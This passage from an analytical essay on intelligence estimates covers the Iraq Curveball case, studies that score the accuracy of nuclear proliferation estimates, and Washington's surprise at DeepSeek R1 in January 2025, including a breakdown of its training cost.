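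Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and Alibek later made a career of his expertise. But two senior defectors who left more than two years apart described the same organisation, and British and American inspectors who visited several of its sites in January 1991 saw equipment that vaccine work could not explain.

Top Soviet leaders knew enough about the biological weapons programme to lie about it. Internal documents published by the journalist David Hoffman (2010) show them debating how to continue the cover-up while the United States and Britain protested. Compartmentation left even insiders below them poorly informed. Alibek based his account of the Sverdlovsk accident, as retold in The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, on what he had overheard from colleagues. He dated the accident to 30 March, while most sources put it in early April. By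 his own account, he also believed that the Americans still had a similar secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing.

Secrecy within a government also misleads foreign spies. A Western agent in the Soviet foreign ministry could have reported in good faith that there was no biological weapons programme. Later, in Iraq, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, so an honest official could have reported weapons that no longer existed.

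### What Iraq had in 1991

Before the Gulf War, American intelligence judged that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later admitted to having made 30,165 litres. It had also armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agent and deployed some of them. These figures come from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the March 2005 report by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed. American agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

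After the war the United Nations sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Their breakthrough on biological weapons came from purchase records. In early 1995 they confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used. The Soviet calcium orders from Bitterfeld had been suspicious for the same reason. In August Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq admitted producing biological weapons. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the destruction of its main biological weapons plant, Al-Hakam.

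By then the weapons were gone. Saddam had found the first inspections more intrusive than he expected, and in 1991 he ordered Kamil to destroy the stocks without telling the inspectors. He kept Al-Hakam but hid its past role in the weapons program. When Kamil told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, they already had good reason to distrust Iraqi officials.

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and American intelligence lost its main source. Over the next four years its judgments became much more alarming.

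| Date | American judgment of Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Iraq is hiding parts of its programme, but will probably wait for weaker inspections or the end of sanctions before restarting production |
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on developing and producing agents |
| December 2000 | A single credible source suggests production, but it is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | Iraq continues to produce at least three agents |
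| October 2002 | "High confidence" that Iraq has biological weapons |

The last judgment comes from a national estimate that the agencies wrote in about three weeks, at a senator's request. They also judged that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons but found no stocks of biological agent and no mobile factories. It found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons programme after 1996, although Iraq's intelligence service had kept up some small-scale research. In May 2003 the CIA judged that two trailers captured by American forces were mobile weapons plants, but the Survey Group later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen.

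### Curveball

The shift after 1999 came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom the Americans codenamed Curveball. He said that Iraq had put biological weapons plants on vehicles to evade inspectors, that one had begun production in 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. His story was plausible because UNSCOM had learned that Iraq once considered mobile plants, and it also explained why nobody could find any plants.

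Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, held Curveball and would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them. (The WMD Commission does not name the country.) The BND passed what he said to the human-intelligence branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without checking the source. The branch's officers considered themselves a "conduit" and thought validation was the analysts' job. But the analysts could only judge whether the reports were consistent and technically sound, not whether Curveball had been where he claimed.

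Several people had doubts about him well before the war.

| When | The doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet him, for a medical evaluation, found him hungover and fluent in English; the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts heard informally; supervisors received it by email on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him | CIA analysts knew, but analysts at other agencies did not |
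| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used | Analysts set it aside, guessing that the wall might be a temporary Iraqi deception |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service thought much of his reporting true, but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators | CIA analysts remained confident in him |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately called him crazy and possibly a fabricator, and warned that his service would deny saying so | CIA operations officers argued against using him; whether they told the agency's leaders is disputed |

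The German official gave his warning over lunch to the head of the CIA division that dealt with his service. The division chief passed it on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had good sources besides Curveball. Other officials knew how much depended on Curveball but later said they had not heard about his problems. Some of the CIA's weapons analysts knew about both his importance and his problems and still trusted him.

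The two sides met on 19 December 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places, not that he knew what happened there. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst as the "master" of the case. The official then drafted a summary stating that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", while acknowledging some remaining questions.

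An example with invented numbers shows how much the agencies could have inferred from Curveball's story, treating his many reports as a single piece of evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% belief that Iraq has mobile plants. If the plants exist, there is a 10% chance that a real witness will reach the West and describe them. Whether or not they exist, there is a 5% chance that an asylum seeker will make up the same story. The analyst is then three times as likely to hear the story if the plants exist (15% against 5%), so hearing it raises the analyst's belief from 40% to 67%. If the witness is also erratic, and liars are twice as likely as honest witnesses to be erratic, the figure falls to 57%. If he turns out to be lying, it returns to 40%.

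### From reports to speeches

The agencies wrote in the October 2002 estimate that their evidence on mobile plants came from "multiple sensitive sources". These were Curveball and three others, who had supplied one report each. One of the three, who was linked to an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress, was already known to be a fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the report came from him to know it was suspect. They began using the report again in July.

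Britain also received Curveball's claims from the Germans, and the Butler review (Committee of Privy Counsellors, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004) traces what happened to them. In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) reported that Iraq supposedly had six mobile centres. In September 2002 a new informant described mobile fermenters that the Iraqi military supposedly used to make a protein supplement for food and animal feed. He was suspicious of the fermenters but did not connect them with biological warfare. On 24 September Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the House of Commons that intelligence "confirms" that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities.

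The British also had inaccurate accounts of Curveball's claims. According to The Independent's *How 'patchy' intelligence became proof Saddam possessed WMD*, Butler concluded that his claims, even when correctly reported, did not support the judgment that Iraq had recently produced stocks of biological agent.

On 27 January 2003 a CIA station warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. President Bush described the mobile laboratories in his State of the Union address the next day. Colin Powell, his secretary of state, spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove anything doubtful from the speech in which he would present the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February. The division chief says he told John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin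 does not remember this conversation. The division chief also says he warned George Tenet, the director, by telephone the night before Powell's speech. Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball.

The commission did not settle who was telling the truth, but it found no evidence that anyone told Powell. His speech used claims from both Curveball and the known fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the warning on the fabricator attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that it included that man's information.

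After the war, CIA analysts in Iraq learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the accident he described. In March 2004 the CIA finally questioned him, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected that he had invented them to win asylum, and found no evidence that the exile group had directed him.

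### Overcorrection, pressure and ambiguity

The commission told Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", the Arms Control Association reported. It considered the agencies' suspicion of Iraq reasonable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, but it blamed them for letting that suspicion become a presumption and for not telling leaders how little evidence they had.

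Both inquiries thought that the earlier underestimate had contributed to the later error. The commission described analysts as "burned" by 1991, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors detected "over-reaction to previous errors". The clearest example is a CIA memorandum on the mobile plants, which stated that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." Groves's staff had reasoned the same way about the German bomb.

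Overcorrection for the earlier mistake does not fully explain the high estimate of Iraq's programme. Iraq revealed the size of that mistake in 1995, but in 1997 the agencies still thought that Iraq would probably wait before restarting production. They sharply raised their estimate only after Curveball appeared in 2000. The earlier mistake seems to have made them readier to believe a bad source. They should have concluded from it that they were poor at measuring Iraq's programme, and allowed for a wider range of possibilities, including a much smaller programme.

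The error about biological weapons also contributed to one about chemical weapons. Some chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little of a programme, until Curveball's reports convinced them that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. They also misread satellite images of ammunition depots. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts didn't know how much it had increased and mistook the extra sightings for extra activity. If trucks visit a depot one day in ten, 20 photographs will show them about twice and 40 will show them about four times, even though activity there has not changed.

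Critics of the Bush and Blair governments blamed politics. The National Security Archive lists charges that ranged from selective use of intelligence to outright distortion. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it questioned denied that it had. Their denials are only moderately strong evidence, since few analysts would admit to bending under pressure and some might not notice that they had. The timing is better evidence, because the agencies raised their estimate in 2000, before Bush took office and before the attacks of September 2001.

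Political pressure is harder to rule out for the later changes, when the agencies dropped caveats they had still included in December 2000. A senior intelligence officer for the Middle East described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable, and some analysts said that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. But in a staff survey in April 2004, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre reported that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytic directorate. The problem therefore does not seem to have been unusually common at the centre.

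The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The British committee examined this and found no deliberate distortion. But it found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 did not include the JIC's warnings about how limited the evidence was, an omission Butler called "a serious weakness", according to RFE/RL (2004). Politics therefore explains how confident the public case was better than it explains the original error.

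Saddam's own behaviour was misleading. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which required him to give up his weapons, but he also wanted to look strong at home and to his neighbours. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who led the Iraq Survey Group, described the weapons as a tool of Saddam's ambitions rather than an end in themselves. Saddam destroyed the stocks but continued to obstruct the inspectors, and weapons analysts never seriously considered that he might have done both. This helps explain why other countries' intelligence services also suspected him. Their agreement was weak evidence, because they shared reports without naming the sources and several were relying on Curveball. But Saddam's behaviour does not explain why the agencies described their evidence as broad when most of it came from Curveball, whom they had not questioned.

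Secrecy kept the British from catching some of their mistakes. The Butler committee criticised the "unduly strict" compartmentation that had kept an important report from defence experts who could have judged its credibility. It also observed that governments tend to remember underestimates and forget overestimates, because they assume that overestimates do less harm.

CIA analysts who wanted to correct the overestimate met resistance. One argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. He told the commission that his office director had accused him of "making waves" and that the weapons centre later asked him to leave. By March 2005 the centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

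## How often nuclear estimates were wrong, and in which direction

The assessments of the Soviet bomb, the missile gap, Vietnam and Iraq are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often assessments go wrong. Legislatures and journalists investigate failures but rarely examine estimates that turned out right. For illustration, suppose agencies write 1,000 estimates and get 900 right. If investigators examine half of the 100 failures and 1% of the successes, the public record will contain 50 failures and nine successes. A reader of that record would think the agencies fail about 85% of the time.

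Famous cases can also mislead about the direction of error. An underestimate comes to light when the rival tests a bomb, and an overestimate when an army invades and finds nothing. If an agency overestimates a programme that later ends without producing a bomb, nothing may happen to expose the mistake. Several political scientists have therefore coded large numbers of nuclear estimates. Their results differ, mostly because they counted different things.

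### Nine countries out of sixteen

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published one such study in *Intelligence and National Security* in 2014. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the roughly 25 states that probably tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch's 2010 magazine article *Weapons grade*, Montgomery reported that summer that American intelligence had overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The cases ran from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

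The 2006 paper tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions. It found that all four contributed, but that policy mattered most, because a government's existing stance towards a country distorted its analysts' conclusions. Montgomery's example was North Korea. In the 1990s, when the United States had some diplomatic contact with it, American analysts estimated that it had enough plutonium for a few bombs. When relations worsened in the early 2000s, the analysts also began to warn of a uranium enrichment programme, a warning Montgomery thought dubious.

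The North Korean example is weaker evidence that policy shaped intelligence than it first seemed. Intelligence and policy hardened at about the same time, but that would also have happened if alarming intelligence had hardened the policy. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a large enrichment plant. This does not prove that the earlier warnings were accurate about timing or scale, but it does show that analysts were right to worry about enrichment.

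### False alarms about allies

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) counted individual judgments instead of countries. In American national estimates from 1957 to 1966, he found 199 testable statements about whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. These are judgments of intention, so they bear only indirectly on capability. He marked a statement right if it put the chance above 50% and the country did seek weapons, or below 50% and the country did not. By this rule, 78% were right.

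The average hides a sharp change. The counts below follow from percentages in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Years | Predicted a weapons effort, rightly | Predicted one, wrongly (false alarm) | Predicted none, rightly | Predicted none, wrongly (miss) | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 4 | 49% |
| 1960–66 | 43 | 8 | 92 | 13 | 87% |

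False alarms, in which analysts predicted weapons programmes that never happened, fell from 42% of all judgments to 5%, while misses stayed at 8 or 9%. Many of the early false alarms concerned friendly countries. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly predicted weapons efforts at least twice for each of Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and he checked several other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy gave the spread of nuclear weapons more attention, but he took office in 1961, and accuracy had already jumped by 1960. Corona satellites began flying at about the time accuracy improved, but they photographed sites in places such as China and Israel, while the estimates improved most for allies. The analysts also did not raise their accuracy by becoming vaguer, since vague judgments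 were slightly less common in the 1960s.

Learning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than 199 judgments suggest, because they come from the estimates of only seven years, two before the change and five after. If the drafters of one estimate wrongly believed that any country able to build a bomb would want one, that single error would produce a dozen false alarms.

### Whether a nuclear rival raises the estimate

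Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* examines when analysts overestimate by comparing American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It scores only finished assessments that an intelligence service or government body had adopted as its own and sent to senior leaders. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and decided on an arsenal in 1989. Argentina never built a bomb and probably never meant to, though it developed much of the technology.

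One of the three propositions he tested, all drawn from theories of international relations, is that analysts overestimate a country when they think it has a rival that is acquiring nuclear weapons. India had two such rivals, China and later Pakistan. In October 1964, days after China's first test, American agencies judged it more likely than not that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. India took two decades longer than that to build such an arsenal.

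The same belief also produced underestimates. In the early 1970s, British and American analysts expected India to act mainly in response to China or Pakistan, so they paid too little attention to its other reasons for a nuclear test. Bollfrass found no sign that Argentina's rivalry with Brazil had raised the estimates for Argentina. He concludes that a nuclear rivalry makes overestimation more likely, but the support for this comes only from part of India's history.

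Treaties mostly helped analysts, because a government's refusal to sign showed which options it wanted to keep. Analysts correctly inferred from India's refusal to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty that it might want weapons. But they wrongly assumed that India would not use foreign equipment supplied for peaceful purposes to produce a nuclear explosion, although Indian officials had openly said that a peaceful explosion would not break their agreements. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied. British analysts had noted that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they cut the remark before sharing their assessment with allied agencies.

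The last proposition, that more information makes assessments more accurate, held for capabilities. West Germany had fairly weak intelligence collection, but it sold nuclear technology to Argentina and understood the Argentine industry well. More information about intentions did not reliably help. An American review after India's 1974 test found that analysts had paid little attention to the few useful reports, and that collectors had assumed "the other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence.

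Across both countries, clear overestimates were a minority of the judgments. Bollfrass summarised his earlier, wider archival study of Cold War estimates for Good Authority, a political science site. The study found that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and continental European ones about half the time. It also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

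### Why the counts disagree

| Study | What it counted | Share right | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Mount | 16 countries that probably sought weapons, 1940s to 1990s | At most 7 of 16 | Mostly too high |
| Miller | 199 American judgments of intention, 1957–66 | 78% | Mostly too high in 1957–58; more misses than false alarms in 1960–66 |
| Good Authority | Cold War estimates by several countries | Over 90% for the US and Britain | Mostly too low since the 1960s |

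Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether one counts assessments or countries. An agency might assess a country once a year for ten years, get nine assessments right and badly overestimate its nuclear capability in the tenth. A count of assessments would show 90% accuracy, but a count of countries might reasonably list the case as an overestimate.

The choice of countries also affects the count. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states that probably tried to get the bomb, so their count leaves out correct judgments that a country was not trying. Miller's count includes many such judgments. Some were easy, such as that Albania and Denmark would not seek nuclear weapons.

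In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith, then one of the CIA's senior estimators, objected to scoring estimates in general. He had once tried to calculate how often the agency's estimates were right, and had given up. He reckoned that they contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them correct and too easy to deserve credit. Counting only the important ones would be fairer, but the result would then depend on who decided what was important.

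Montgomery counted North Korea among the overestimates, but Bollfrass wrote in Good Authority that American intelligence had underestimated the country's ability to build weapons. Bollfrass added that intelligence warnings from decades earlier had correctly predicted roughly when North Korea would be able to strike the American mainland. All three verdicts could be right, because they concern different judgments at different times.

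### What is hard to score

Researchers can check only the estimates that governments have released. A 1972 West German intelligence study of India's nuclear energy is still secret, and there are no public American assessments of India for several years after 1974. Agencies are likely to hold back papers that would expose a valuable source, and those papers may be among their best. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing estimates would make the record look better or worse.

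Many estimates are also too vague to score as right or wrong. Miller excluded 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because they used words such as "could" or "might". Others specify a date but leave the event unclear. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not "develop a nuclear capability" within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later and called it a peaceful explosion. The prediction was literally correct, but it could have misled a minister who relied on it.

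A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If American leaders read that West Germany may want the bomb and then press it not to build one, a researcher who later scores the estimate will record a false alarm. According to Miller's *Online Appendix*, the estimates of West Germany in 1960 and 1961 left out American opposition as a reason for restraint. Some of the false alarms of the 1950s may therefore have been reasonable forecasts that proved wrong partly because of American policy. Historians disagree similarly about Argentina. Some think that American pressure stopped a weapons programme, while others, including Bollfrass, doubt that there was one.

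Coders know how events turned out, and this affects how they read ambiguous estimates. In a September 1962 estimate, American agencies discussed at length whether the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Smith, the agencies never even wrote that the Soviets "probably" would not, although he admits that the estimate gave that impression. After the missiles were discovered, Robert Kennedy said the agencies had ruled them out "without reservation". The estimate was wrong if coders score the impression it gave, but its wording is too vague to score.

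Even a careful researcher can classify the same estimates inconsistently. Bollfrass calls a British report of December 1973 prescient because it said India might develop peaceful nuclear explosives, but later in the article he quotes the same report as an example of how the focus on China blinded analysts to India's plans. He also describes American assessments of Argentina in the 1970s as accurate, then refers to their "systematic" overestimation.

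The counts still have value despite these problems. When Miller repeated his analysis with another scholar's list of which countries had sought weapons and when, his accuracy figure fell only from 78% to 75%, and he found the same improvement in the 1960s. Large differences such as the 1960s improvement probably survive disagreements about coding. Bollfrass's ratio of ten to one may be less secure, because if fewer than a tenth of the estimates were wrong, reclassifying a handful of cases would change the ratio a good deal.

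### Whether secrecy produces underestimates

States often succeed in hiding a particular building, and in this respect the record supports the expectation that denial leads to underestimates. Argentina built its uranium enrichment plant in secret, and Bollfrass found no assessment that mentioned it before Argentina announced it in 1983. The CIA later claimed to have known about the plant since 1981.

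Analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's progress before its 1949 test and overestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 2002. Both governments were secretive, so secrecy does not necessarily push a whole estimate down. Some errors came from uncertainty about intentions. India did not hide its nuclear facilities, but analysts still failed to foresee its test because they were unsure what its leaders would decide. The false alarms of 1957 and 1958 also mostly concerned intentions, often those of allies.

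Overestimates can also arise where nobody is hiding anything. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were about checkable facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both directions, but more so about claims they believed. An official who asks whether a rival has a weapon may therefore lean towards yes before seeing any secret evidence.

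The officials answered a survey quickly, whereas agencies review their formal estimates at length. That review may remove some of this bias or even reverse it. The same article describes an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident.

Together, the counts support the claim that secrecy widens the range of reasonable estimates, and that analysts' assumptions determine where in that range their estimates fall. This is weaker than the claim that secrecy produces underestimates. None of the studies tests even the weaker claim directly, because none compares secretive programmes with otherwise similar open ones.

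### Which error costs more

Which error a government should fear more depends on the decision it faces, so knowing which error is more common is not enough. The table shows three possible responses to a suspected secret bomb programme, with losses in invented units. To minimise its expected losses, a government should act when the probability of a programme is above the figure in the last column, which is the first loss divided by the sum of the two.

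| Decision | Cost of acting if there is no programme | Cost of not acting if there is one | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more inspections | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Impose sanctions | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Bomb the suspected sites | 100 | 50 | 67% |

Suppose analysts believe the probability of a bomb is 30%, and at that level the government should seek inspections and impose sanctions but not bomb. If they raise the figure to 70% because they think missing a bomb would be the worse mistake, they make the case for an air strike. If they lower it to 10% because they fear a war, they remove the case for sanctions. Analysts should therefore report the probability as they see it and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences of a mistake.

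A single judgment often informs several decisions. In November 2007 American agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. According to a CIA case study, this seemed to undercut both the argument for attacking Iran and the Bush administration's international campaign for sanctions, although Iran was still testing missiles and had resumed enriching uranium. If the judgment understated Iran's nuclear progress, it made an unnecessary war less likely but also hindered a useful sanctions campaign.

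## The surprise over DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and senators were asking whether the model was as good as DeepSeek claimed. Unlike the Soviet Union and Iraq, which had hidden their weapons programmes, DeepSeek had published much of the evidence of what it could do.

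### What DeepSeek had already published

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. It is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023 and belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, revealed most of the steps towards R1 in the year before the release.

| Date | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|
| During 2024 | Papers on a cheaper model design and a cheaper training method, both of which it later used for R1 |
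| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model that anyone could try on its website |
| December 2024 | V3, the model underlying R1, with a report on its design and training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |

The design divides a model into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them at a time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

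*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to each question and a program checks them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual alternative takes more computing because it needs a second model, often as large as the first, to judge the answers. Using group relative policy optimisation and no human examples of reasoning, DeepSeek raised the score of an experimental version of R1 from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

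Outsiders did not know that result before January, but they knew about the preview. DeepSeek (2024) said the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests and promised to release open models soon. OpenAI had launched o1-preview only two months earlier (Dataconomy, 2024). *Reasoning Revealed* (2024) reports DeepSeek's own figures, in which the preview scored 52.5% on the high-school competition against 44.6% for o1-preview and led on three of six tests.

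People who followed AI closely were already checking DeepSeek's test scores. In an online discussion headed *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a commenter noticed that DeepSeek listed an older OpenAI model at 76.6% on one test, while OpenAI's announcement of o1 listed the same model at 60.3%. The commenter traced the higher figure to an earlier OpenAI announcement. In the V3 report, DeepSeek said it had used a model from its "R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning.

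### Who was surprised

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He thought they had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had few sources inside Chinese technology companies.

OpenAI was surprised too, although it had estimated its lead accurately. Katrina Mulligan, who manages its relations with military and intelligence officials, described the estimate at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in five months. OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory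 to be the first to catch up, and Mulligan called it a "jarring moment".

Some officials therefore had an accurate date in 2024 but did not know which developer to expect. In November, DeepSeek announced a preview of its reasoning model. Anyone who combined the date with this announcement could have predicted an openly available Chinese reasoning model by early 2025, but it is not publicly known whether anyone in government did.

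Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, met a group of the university's AI researchers a couple of weeks after the news. She recalled that DeepSeek had not surprised any of the AI faculty, because they had followed it for a couple of years (Economy and Zegart, 2025). Elizabeth Economy had heard the same from people at American AI companies, which does not fit Mulligan's account. Both groups were speaking after the event, when people can wrongly remember having expected it. The online discussion in November is better evidence that specialists were paying attention.

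### Collection, combination or attention

Warner's complaint about sources inside Chinese companies suggests a failure to collect intelligence, but Washington did not need spies to learn that DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model. The company had put one on its website two months earlier. Spies might have learned how many chips DeepSeek had or what it was still working on.

There is more evidence of a failure to combine information. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Private analysts had also written about the company. But intelligence officers must clear bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American firms, because the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". Intelligence analysts had no easy way to gather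 what was known in universities, companies and at least one part of the Defense Department.

The article also lists older clues, including admiring profiles in the Chinese press in 2023 and a large new office, but these are less convincing. If, to use an invented number, 50 Chinese start-ups had received similar coverage and one went on to match OpenAI, the coverage alone would have justified giving each a 2% chance of doing so. The November preview was a much better clue because people could test it.

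Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, blamed the surprise on a lack of expertise. Fist (2025) told a House committee in April that DeepSeek's research had been public and its reliance on American chips well known, yet the company's impact had caught Washington off guard. Officials therefore relied at first only on DeepSeek's own account of its capabilities. Fist wanted the government to have a standing team that could make its own assessments.

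Comments from Congress that week support him. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Warner asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Senator John Cornyn said someone had suggested to him that China might be lying. Both doubts were reasonable, but Warner's question already had a partial answer. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Such votes reflect users' preferences more than a model's capabilities, but they were evidence that did not come from DeepSeek itself.

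Inattention, made worse by a shortage of people who could judge technical claims, best explains the public record. But that record is incomplete because what the agencies knew is classified. An analyst may have written an accurate warning in December that nobody senior read. If so, the failure was in delivering the warning, which Betts considered a more common problem than failing to warn.

### What six million dollars paid for

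American technology shares fell on Monday 27 January and partly recovered later that week (Froman, *DeepSeek*, 2025). Investors feared that if a Chinese start-up could match Silicon Valley cheaply with less advanced chips, American AI companies and Nvidia, which makes most of their chips, were worth less than they had thought. The cost figure behind much of this fear had been public since December.

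The cost figure came from the V3 report, where DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek published the extra cost of R1 later, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

| Item | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | In the original figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
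| Main training of V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | Yes |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | Yes |
| Final training of V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million | Yes |
| Turning V3 into R1, including experiments and data | 147,000 | $0.294 million | No |
| Earlier research and trial runs for V3 | Not published | Not published | No |

The first three rows add up to $5.576 million. Many people mistook this for the cost of R1, but the error made little difference, since adding R1 brings the total to only $5.87 million. Leaving out the research mattered much more. DeepSeek stated plainly in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and because it is based on chip rental, it also excludes researchers' salaries.

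It was also a mistake to compare the figure with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were spending, because most of that money was for data centres that they would use for years and for many purposes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type with reduced capabilities made for the Chinese market. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $61 million to buy, more than ten times what DeepSeek counted for two months' use.

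Outsiders could roughly check whether the claimed chip-hours were plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fist calculated that 2,000 H800s would need about three months to train V3. DeepSeek reported slightly less than two, which is not suspiciously fast. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the published model, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens. To have secretly used ten times as many chip-hours on this run, DeepSeek would have had to train on far more text than it admitted or use its chips very inefficiently.

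Fist argued that people should have expected roughly this low a cost. He estimated that V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had reportedly finished training eight months earlier, and cost about a tenth as much to train. Across the industry, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year.

The trend explains only part of the difference. A cost that falls fourfold in a year falls about 2.5-fold in eight months, which leaves another factor of four unexplained. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than the trend by that much, or the estimate for Claude may be too high, since it comes from outsiders. The cost was lower than the trend predicted, but not by nearly as much as the market reaction implied.

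### Hidden chips and claims of exaggeration

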